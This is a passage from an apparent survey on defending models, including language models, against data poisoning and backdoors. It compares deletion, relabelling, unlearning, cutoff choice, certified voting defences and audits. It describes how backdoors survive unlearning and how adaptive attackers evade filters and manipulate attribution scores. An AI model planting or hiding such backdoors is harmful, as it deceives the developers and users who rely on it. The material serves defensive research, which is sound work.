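Elsewhere in Tulu 3, examples with Python error messages, simple programming tasks and arithmetic told as a story tended to rank highly. Filtering removed only 8% of NuminaMath, a collection of maths problems, although He and colleagues had found maths to be especially risky. Reddy and colleagues stress that these patterns are only correlations. They released the filtered dataset with a tool for making other versions, so researchers could remove just the examples with Python errors, retrain, and test whether the model becomes harder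 to jailbreak.

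## Removing, relabelling, unlearning and retraining

Flagging an example doesn't change the model. The developer still has to change the training data or the model's parameters, and most of the options amount to choosing a new weight for each flagged example. If wᵢ is the weight of example i, training minimises

(1/n) · [w₁·L(z₁, θ) + … + wₙ·L(zₙ, θ)]

Ordinary training gives every example a weight of 1 in the loss. Deleting an example sets its weight to 0, and reweighting uses a value in between. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the flagged examples, which acts like giving them a negative weight.

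Suppose a model fits the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with their mean, and the 10 is poison. If the 10 has weight w, the fit is (6 + 10w)/(3 + w). A weight of 1 gives 4, a weight of ½ gives about 3.1, and a weight of 0 gives 2, the mean of the clean numbers. A weight of −1 gives −2, which is lower than any of the clean numbers. At −3 the loss has no minimum, so a developer who uses gradient ascent has to decide when to stop.

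### Deleting, reweighting and relabelling

Deleting the poison and retraining from scratch requires a full training run. If the list of poisoned examples is complete, the new model is free of the attack and loses only what it would have learned from any clean examples that were also deleted.

Retraining is slow after pretraining but can be quick after fine-tuning. Thota and Nilizadeh compared methods on nine summarisation models. Fine-tuning again without the poison took 18 minutes and removed all of the poisoned behaviour, while unlearning by gradient ascent took 14 minutes and removed 85% of it. Their overall estimate that unlearning gives a four- to sixfold saving therefore doesn't hold for small models. For larger ones, unlearning took about eight minutes and retraining took several hours.

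A developer can also prepare for retraining. SISA splits the data into parts and trains a separate model on each, so that only the models whose part contained poison need retraining. With ten parts, SISA took 22 minutes in the same comparison and removed 76% of the poisoned behaviour. If the poison is in all ten parts, the developer has to retrain all ten models.

Lowering an example's weight also requires retraining, but it does less harm when the detector was wrong, because the model can still learn something from the example. But poisoned examples also keep some of their effect. 500 poisoned images with a weight of 0.2 have about as much influence on each training step as 100 with full weight, and a large network may still fit them if training continues for long enough.

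Relabelling poisoned examples can do more than deleting them. Correcting the label on a picture of a stop sign with a sticker teaches a network to ignore the sticker, while deleting the picture teaches it nothing about stickers. Relabelled examples can therefore counteract poison that the detector missed. This may be why swapping the accepted and rejected answers in pairs from OLMo 2's preference data reduced harmful answers more than deleting those pairs did.

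Relabelling requires somebody to supply the correct labels, and a program that automatically relabels flagged examples will add an error wherever it flags a clean one. Relabelling does not help against clean-label poison, whose labels are already correct.

### When the developer finds only some of the poison

Research on unlearning began with privacy, where users ask a company to delete their data and the company knows exactly which examples to remove. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied the harder case in which a developer has found only some of the bad examples but wants to remove the effect of all of them. They call this task corrective unlearning.

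In one experiment, researchers added a white patch to 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and labelled them all as one class. They then gave each method they were testing a list of poisoned images, randomly chosen from the 500, that covered between 10% and 100% of them. Retraining without the listed images removed the backdoor when the list was complete, but brought no improvement when the list covered less than 80% of the poisoned images. A developer who found a random half of them and retrained would therefore get a new model with the same backdoor, because 250 poisoned images would still be in the data. The results were similar when only 0.2% of the data was poisoned.

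Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks the parameters that matter far more for the loss on the flagged examples than for the loss on the rest of the data. It weakened the backdoor when only 50 of the 500 poisoned images had been identified, but accuracy on ordinary images fell by 8.9 percentage points.

SSD failed completely in a second test, where Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. They think a backdoor depends on a few parameters, while confusion between two classes is spread over many. Some parameters were about 800 times as important for the flagged images as for the others in the backdoor test, but this ratio never reached 200 for the cats and dogs. Retraining improved steadily in the second test as the list of flagged images grew, so the better method depended on the kind of bad data.

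The 80% figure applies to a random sample of the poison, like one a developer might find by checking random examples by hand. Attribution tends to find the most influential examples first, so a shorter list can be enough, as it was when Δ-Influence found only a fifth of the Witches' Brew images.

### When the developer knows all of it

Unlearning can fail even when every poisoned example is known. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) gave eight unlearning methods all the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. They tested the methods on CIFAR-10 image classifiers and a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to classify film reviews. None matched retraining at removing the effects of either the Witches' Brew attack on the image classifier or a trigger word on GPT-2.

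The results depended heavily on the attack. In one test, 1,250 poisoned images lowered the classifier's overall accuracy to 69.6%. Continued training on the remaining data raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining. Resetting and retraining only the last layers gave an accuracy of 43.3%, and gradient ascent reduced accuracy to chance. But continued training typically failed against attacks on particular inputs, though the model's general accuracy stayed high.

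*MUBox* (2025) also assumed that the developer had identified all the poison. Three of the methods it tested on CIFAR-10 could undo the effect of flipped labels but left a backdoor with a high success rate.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simple linear models. The first is that poison moves the parameters further than the same number of clean examples would, so undoing it takes more training steps than the budget allowed. The second is that the change needed to remove the poison was almost perpendicular to the gradients of the clean examples, so training on clean data hardly moved the model in that direction.

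*Subtract the Corruption* (2025) reports the same problem in a larger image model, DINOv3. Continued training left a backdoor's success rate at 100% whether 2%, 10% or 20% of the data was poisoned. The paper's method, CUTS, estimates how the corruption changed the parameters and subtracts that change. It reduced the success rate to about 2% but also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5 to 18 percentage points.

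### When the list contains false alarms

In these experiments, every example on the list was poisoned, but a real detector may flag mostly clean examples. Li and colleagues therefore tested five algorithms on the images flagged by Δ-Influence, which looks for examples whose influence drops when the failing input changes. For the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, about 2,300 of the roughly 2,800 flagged images were clean.

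The table compares their results with those of Goel and colleagues. SCRUB trains the model to move away from its original answers on the flagged examples while keeping them on the rest. Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate an untrained network on the flagged examples.

| Algorithm | Backdoor with 10% of the poison listed (Goel) | Average change in CIFAR-10 accuracy, in points (Goel) | List with many false alarms (Li) |
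|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Remained | +0.8 | Removed the poison, kept accuracy |
| Continued training | Remained | +1.0 | Removed the poison, kept accuracy |
| SSD | Largely removed | −8.9 | Removed the poison, lost accuracy |
| SCRUB | Remained | +0.7 | Removed the poison, lost accuracy |
| Bad Teacher | Remained | +0.3 | Failed |

False alarms do little harm in retraining or continued training, because the model only has slightly less data to learn from. With SCRUB, each false alarm pushes the model away from a correct answer. When Li and colleagues gave SCRUB the less precise lists from EK-FAC, activation clustering and spectral signatures, the attacks stopped working, but the resulting classifiers were no better than untrained networks.

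Li and colleagues recommend either retraining or continued training. On Imagenette, which has larger pictures, continued training gave notably higher accuracy than retraining. Continued training worked for them but failed against Witches' Brew in Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests, and the two results are hard to reconcile. The teams used different amounts of poison and different training procedures. The images Li's team removed also included thousands of clean ones, some of which may have supported the attack. A developer could try continued training first, but should be ready to retrain if the attack still works.

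### Corrective unlearning in language models

Researchers often judge unlearning by whether a language model stops reproducing certain text. *Position* (2026) argues that poisoning is a more revealing test, because poisoned examples are meant to change the model's behaviour, and the model may never repeat them.

Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *RapidUn*, assume that the developer no longer has the full training data, only a few bad examples and about three times as many clean ones. RapidUn combines gradient ascent on the bad examples with ordinary training on the clean ones:

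loss = (weighted loss on clean examples) − α · (weighted loss on bad examples)

The number α controls how strongly the model forgets. The weights come from influence scores, and a bad example gets a high weight if it strongly influences the other bad examples and has little effect on the clean ones. The method standardises these scores, takes their exponentials within set limits, and divides by the average so that the weights average 1. For example, standardised scores of 1 and −1 would become weights of about 1.8 and 0.2.

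The team poisoned about 10% of the data with triggers and answers in the style of science fiction. On Llama-3-8B, RapidUn reduced the attack success rate more than plain gradient ascent did, including on unfamiliar kinds of trigger. With the Alpaca data, it was 77 times as fast as retraining on the clean data. But the planted answers were unrelated to the questions, so a subtler backdoor might be harder to separate from normal behaviour.

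Other methods work from the trigger instead of the poisoned examples. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) trains a backdoored model to state its trigger, then uses the trigger for unlearning. Attack success fell to 5.1% or less for all five backdoors tested. The model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by only 0.3%, but its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, fell by 10.4%.

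Unlearning one backdoor sometimes removes others. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models with up to eight backdoors each, which triggered behaviours such as switching to French, writing in capitals or producing a fixed sentence. To remove a backdoor, they inserted its trigger into ordinary text and kept the original continuation, which is a form of relabelling. This took 20 training steps and about 200 examples with the trigger.

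In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German trigger also suppressed the French one, as did unlearning the triggers for upper and lower case. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers left the backdoors intact, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the result. Removing one backdoor suppressed another most strongly when the two removals changed the model's activations in similar ways. The two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence largely survived the removal of the others.

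Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant harmless backdoors and then unlearn them, hoping to remove an attacker's backdoor as well. But all the triggers the researchers added were sequences of three unusual words, placed in the text in the same way. An attacker's trigger might look quite different, and developers would have no direct way to check that the backdoor was gone.

### Choosing a cutoff

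Whichever method the developer uses, they have to decide how suspicious an example must be before they act on it. Let q be the probability that an example is poisoned, M the cost of missing a poisoned example and C the cost of losing a clean one. Keeping the example has an expected cost of q·M and removing it (1 − q)·C, so removal is better if

q > C / (C + M)

If missing a poisoned example is 99 times as bad as losing a clean one, the developer should remove every example with more than a 1% chance of being poisoned. Most detectors produce scores rather than probabilities, but a developer can estimate the probabilities by checking a sample of examples at several score levels.

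The rule treats each missed example as equally costly, which isn't true of a backdoor. Suppose 250 of 100,000 fine-tuning examples are poisoned, and the attack fails if no more than 100 of them remain:

| Cutoff | Examples removed | Poison remaining | Clean examples lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 500 | 130 | 380 |
| Medium | 3,000 | 60 | 2,810 |
| Loose | 20,000 | 5 | 19,755 |

The medium and loose cutoffs both stop the attack, but the strict one doesn't. The loose cutoff removes 17,000 more clean examples than the medium one for no further benefit. A real developer doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned or how much poison the attack needs to work.

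A developer who knows of a specific failure can loosen the cutoff in steps, as Hammoudeh and Lowd's FIT does. If no failure is known, they can remove increasing amounts of random data until the model's performance suffers, and use that amount as a rough limit. Results from the filter behind SafeTulu, which removed 40% of the data, show that removing more isn't always safer.

Random removal also underestimates the harm to rare groups, because detectors don't flag examples at random. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 examples are in Icelandic, and the detector flags 400 of them because they look unusual. Removing 3,000 random examples would have removed only about 15 of the Icelandic ones. If accuracy in Icelandic then falls from 80% to 40%, and Icelandic makes up 0.5% of the test questions, overall accuracy falls by 0.2 points, which the developer could easily mistake for noise.

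Goel and colleagues cite earlier evidence that making a model less sensitive to small groups in its data can harm both accuracy and fairness. A developer can measure accuracy separately for each language, region or other group, and have a person check the flagged examples when one group loses an unusually large share of its examples. A separate cutoff for each group also helps, but exempting a group completely would give an attacker an obvious place to put the poison.

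### Testing the result

To tell whether a lower attack success rate after removal is due to the detector's choices, the developer also needs a model trained after removing the same number of random examples. Random removal alone can bring part of the benefit, as it did for one of the SafeTulu models. Ideally, the random examples should come from the same classes or sources as the flagged ones. Otherwise, the comparison may only show that one source was worse than the others. For unlearning, the equivalent control is the same number of training steps on clean data, as in Bouger and colleagues' experiment.

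Several random seeds are also necessary, especially for attacks on a single input, where each run shows only whether the attack succeeded or failed. If such an attack fails in all three runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. With eight runs, the number Pawelczyk and colleagues typically used for image classifiers, the upper limit is 31%. It takes 59 runs without a success to bring the limit below 5%.

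The developer should choose the settings without looking at the attack used for the final test. SSD is very sensitive to its settings, and Li and colleagues tried every combination of three thresholds and three strengths. The setting with the best general accuracy can leave the backdoor in place, and finding the one with the lowest attack success rate requires knowing the trigger. Goel and colleagues instead used the average of validation accuracy and the share of flagged examples whose predicted class changes, both of which a developer can calculate without the trigger. Testing separately on a different kind of attack is still worthwhile, because SSD would have looked promising if tested only on the backdoor.

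Poison can also leave traces that don't show up in the model's answers. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested for this by adding faint random noise to some training images and keeping a record of it. After unlearning, they calculated the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixels of each original image and compared it with the noise ξ, whose standard deviation is ε:

score = (g · ξ) / (ε · ‖g‖)

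The scores average about zero if the noise no longer affects the model. A clearly higher average means the model still depends on images that unlearning was supposed to remove. A standard privacy test, which checks whether the loss on the deleted examples is suspiciously low, suggested that most of the methods had worked, but the noise test showed that none had fully removed the images' influence.

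## What can be guaranteed against an attacker who knows the filter

Researchers tested most of the filters described so far against fixed attacks, but an attacker may read about a filter and adapt to it. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) found that attacks designed to evade filters could get past many common outlier detectors. A guarantee requires proving a limit on the damage that any attack can do under stated assumptions, because testing can't cover attacks that nobody has tried yet.

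### How an outlier filter limits the damage

An outlier filter may miss many poisoned examples, but it restricts where they can be. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) uses this restriction to bound the trained model's loss. The feasible set, F, is the set of all examples the filter would accept. In the paper's tests, the filter accepted an example only if it was close to the average of its class, both in overall distance and along the line between the two class averages.

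The attacker knows the filter and the clean data, and adds poisoned examples equal to a share ε of the n clean ones. The bound then takes three steps:

1. The model's average loss on new inputs is about the same as on the clean training examples.
2. That average is no larger than the total loss on clean and poisoned examples divided by n, because no example has a negative loss.
3. Training makes this total as small as possible, so the total would be at least as large for any other parameters θ. For a fixed θ, the worst attack puts every poisoned example at the point in F where its loss is highest.

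For any θ, the loss on new inputs is therefore at most about

(average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε · (highest loss of θ on any example in F)

Suppose θ has an average clean loss of 0.05, no example in F has a loss above 2, and ε is 3%. The bound is then 0.05 + 0.03 · 2 = 0.11. If a looser filter accepted an example with a loss of 20, the bound would be 0.65. An algorithm can search for the θ that gives the lowest bound. With the loss that Steinhardt and colleagues used, a wrong answer has a loss of at least 1, so the bound also limits the error rate.

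The bound was tested on two image tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s and dogs from fish. Even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data, it guaranteed error rates below 7% and 10% respectively, and none of the attacks tried pushed either above 4%. Film reviews were much harder to protect. Adding 3% poison raised the error rate from 12% to 23% despite the filter. The reviews contained almost 90,000 distinct words, many irrelevant to the classification, which gave the attacker many ways to make poison that passed the filter.

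The bound assumes that there is enough data for the first step to hold, and that the filter doesn't remove clean examples that matter much to the model. It also requires a convex loss, where every local minimum is a global minimum, so it doesn't apply to ordinary neural networks.

The 7% and 10% figures also depend on the filter using the true class averages, which a real filter has to estimate from data that includes the poison. With estimated averages and 30% poison, the error rate on the digits rose to 40%. The team could still certify both image tasks with up to 5% poison. Calculating the bound requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using it to compare filters at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed model.

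### Sever and the direction of the gradients

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, designed a filter that remains reliable when its own statistics include poison. Sever works as follows:

1. Train the model on all the remaining examples.
2. Calculate each example's gradient and subtract the average gradient.
3. Score each example as in spectral signatures, but by the squared position of its gradient along the direction in which the gradients vary most.
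4. If the total score is above a threshold, remove some of the highest-scoring examples and return to the first step. Otherwise, stop.

To change the model much, a small group of poisoned examples must have large gradients that point in a similar direction. Suppose they make up a share ε of the data, and their gradients are a distance D from the others along some direction. They shift the average gradient by εD and add about εD² to the variance in that direction. If the filter tolerates an extra variance of σ², D can be at most σ/√ε, so the shift is at most

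ε · σ/√ε = σ√ε

With 1% poison and σ = 1, the average gradient can shift by at most 0.1.

A filter that only removes gradients far from the average is much weaker. If a model has 10,000 parameters and the clean gradients have a variance of 1 in every direction, a typical clean gradient is about √10,000 = 100 from the average. Poisoned gradients at that distance wouldn't stand out, and if they made up 1% of all gradients, they could shift the average by 1, ten times Sever's limit. The possible shift grows with the number of parameters, while Sever's limit doesn't.

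Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that, with at least 90% probability, Sever reaches a point where the gradient of the true loss has a norm of at most a constant times σ√ε, plus any error from the training algorithm. The true loss is the average loss over the distribution that the clean data comes from. The proof assumes that the clean gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, whatever the model's parameters, and that their average is within σ√ε of the true loss's gradient.

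For a convex loss, a small slope means the model is close to the best one. For a neural network, the guarantee is weaker because the loss can be flat far from the best model.

On a spam dataset with 1% poison, models trained after filtering with Sever had an error rate of at most 7.3% under every attack tested. The error rate was 13.4% to 20.5% with the other filters and 3% for a model trained without poison. With 3% poison, six of 48 attacks were much more effective against Sever, raising the error rate to as much as 13.5%. The model had at first classified some of the poisoned emails correctly, so their gradients were zero, and they stood out only after Sever had removed others. A third round of filtering reduced the error rate to 7.4% or less for all six attacks.

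These experiments used a simpler version of Sever, with a fixed number of rounds and a removal rate based on the true amount of poison. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) say that most of the defences they review unrealistically assume a known share of poison. They add that the conditions behind provable filters such as Sever don't usually hold when attackers also try to avoid detection. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real data often varies greatly along a few directions, which makes σ large and the guarantee weak.

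Both guarantees also concern average loss, which targeted attacks and backdoors can leave almost unchanged.

### Training many models and taking a vote

A backdoor can be indistinguishable from a natural feature, so a guarantee against all backdoors can't depend on detecting them. Levine and Feizi (2020) avoid detection in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. They split the training data into k parts, train a separate model on each, and let the models vote on every new input. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the example's content, such as the sum of its pixel values, so adding or removing one example doesn't move any others. Training must also be repeatable, so each model has a fixed random seed.

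Suppose 50 models vote on a picture of a stop sign with a sticker. Thirty-five vote for "stop sign", 11 for "speed limit" and four for other answers. Each poisoned example is in only one model's part of the training data, so it can change only one vote. The attacker does best by turning "stop sign" votes into "speed limit" votes, because each switch reduces the lead by two. Eleven poisoned examples can bring the vote to 24 to 22, which doesn't change the answer, and twelve can only produce a tie at 23 to 23.

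If n₁ is the number of votes for the winner and n₂ the number for the runner-up, the answer is safe from

(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2

insertions or deletions, rounded down. Here t is 1 if the runner-up wins ties and 0 if the leader does, so the result is 11 or 12. An altered example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because its new content may put it in a different part. A vote that is safe from 11 changes is therefore safe from only five altered examples.

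This number is called a certificate, and the defender can calculate it for each input without any clean data. If the training set contains at most 11 inserted examples, the answer is the same as it would have been without them, though it may still be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger wouldn't fool the vote of models trained on clean data.

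The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The median certificate is the number of changes at which half of all test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Parts | Median certificate | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of a single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
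| Traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | None | 44.5% | 23.2% |

A certificate can't exceed half the number of parts, so large certificates require many parts, which leaves each model with less data. With 1,000 parts, each CIFAR-10 model trains on about 50 images, and the vote is wrong more than half the time.

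Even the best CIFAR-10 result covers only nine poisoned images out of 50,000, while most of the attacks on that dataset in earlier sections used between 50 and 2,500. Its 70% accuracy is also far below the 95% that Han and colleagues' undefended networks reached, although those networks used a different design.

The certificates are much larger if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then share features learned from all the pictures, and each uses only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts, this version had a median certificate of 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 and an accuracy of 89%.

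### Fewer parts and better learners

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtained larger certificates by training several models on each example. But according to the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if accurate predictions require at least n clean examples, no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. If this is true, partitioning is close to the best possible defence when it uses the most data-efficient learner. Larger certificates would then have to come mainly from models that learn from fewer examples.

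Some certificates are also smaller than they need to be, because they assume a single poisoned example can always change a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many changed labels each model can withstand. If each of the 50 models in the earlier example needed at least three changed labels to switch its vote, switching 12 votes would require at least 36 changed labels, and the certificate would rise from 11 to 35.

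On CIFAR-10, the method certified robustness to a median of 219 changed labels when the training data was split into ten parts, compared with 173 when it was split into 1,000. In several tests, one model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than a vote, so it is unclear whether partitioning helps when the individual models are robust. However, these results cover only changed labels, and the calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

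Partitioning remains difficult when there is little data to divide. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studied models that learn from networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other. When the attacker could change both labels and links, the method could divide the data into only about ten parts and certified almost nothing against even one change.

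### Certificates for language models

Voting on generated text is harder because one changed token affects everything that follows. In Ghitu and Wicker's *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), the models vote on each token, then all continue from the winning token. The certificate for a passage is the smallest certificate among its tokens.

Ghitu and Wicker distinguish between stability, meaning that no token changes, and validity, meaning that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Validity is often easier to guarantee. In the vote of 35 to 11, for example, 12 or 13 poisoned examples could put the runner-up first, depending on the rule for ties, but the attacker would need 18 to make an answer with no votes win.

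Their largest test used 50,000 examples of an assistant choosing software tools. They divided the examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a language model with a billion parameters on each. Because the model was pretrained, 100 examples per part were enough to raise its accuracy at choosing the right tool from 40% to 67%. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the choice.

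Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics card took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but take far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the vote about six times as fast, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could change every vote.

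Certificates for longer answers were much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker also divided a set of human preferences between answers into 20 parts. The best voting rule guaranteed, on average, about the first eight tokens of an answer with one poisoned example and about one token with nine.

The vote can still help when the certificate doesn't apply. In another test, the attacker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far beyond what the certificate can cover with 20 models. The attack success rate was as high as 49% for a single model but never above 6% for the vote, possibly because each model had trained on only a twentieth of the poisoned examples.

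### Records and audits alongside the filter

Certificates still guarantee too little or take too much compute for most large models, so developers will probably continue to rely on filters. But *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven data-level defences against its attack on language models, and all eleven failed.

Attackers can also manipulate attribution scores, as *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024), Wang and Deng's *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) and *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) report. Much of this research concerns people who want higher scores to earn more for their data, while someone hiding poisoned data would want lower scores.

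Researchers have begun to seek guarantees for the scores themselves. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) calculates a range that each influence score stays within if the training data changes by no more than a set amount. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the ranges for deep networks were too wide to guarantee the order of any pair of examples.

Draganov and colleagues conclude that developers need to combine records of where data came from (provenance), checks on the whole dataset, and audits of the trained model. Provenance records are useful even when a poisoned example looks perfectly normal, because if a developer learns that one supplier is dishonest, they can remove everything that supplier sent.

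Such records can also make certificates more meaningful. A guarantee against 11 poisoned examples is of little use if one contributor can submit thousands. But if the developer puts all of a contributor's examples in the same part, 11 dishonest contributors can't overturn a vote of 35 to 11, however many examples each adds. This works only if contributors can't pose as several people.

Training records can reveal whether someone inside the company used data that they didn't declare. In Seddik, Souihi and colleagues' *Pots* (2025), an auditor starts from the same checkpoint as the trainer and repeats one training step with the declared data and settings, updating only the last layer or layers, then compares those layers with the trainer's. A difference larger than normal variation between runs suggests that the trainer did something other than what they declared. The check takes about a third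 as long as the training step, but the team tested it only on models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. It also can't detect poison in the declared data, because the auditor would train on the same poison.

An audit of the finished model looks for the planted behaviour, so it can work even if the poisoned examples look harmless. Draganov and colleagues questioned their models directly, had another language model interrogate them over several steps, and gave some of them the start of a revealing sentence to complete. These audits sometimes detected the attack, but they did worse when the behaviour depended on a trigger.

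Thota and Nilizadeh's audit measures how sensitive summarisation models are to small changes in a document. It still flagged 95% to 98% of the poisoned models when the attackers knew about the defence. An audit like this doesn't identify the poisoned examples, but it can give an investigator a failure to trace back to them.
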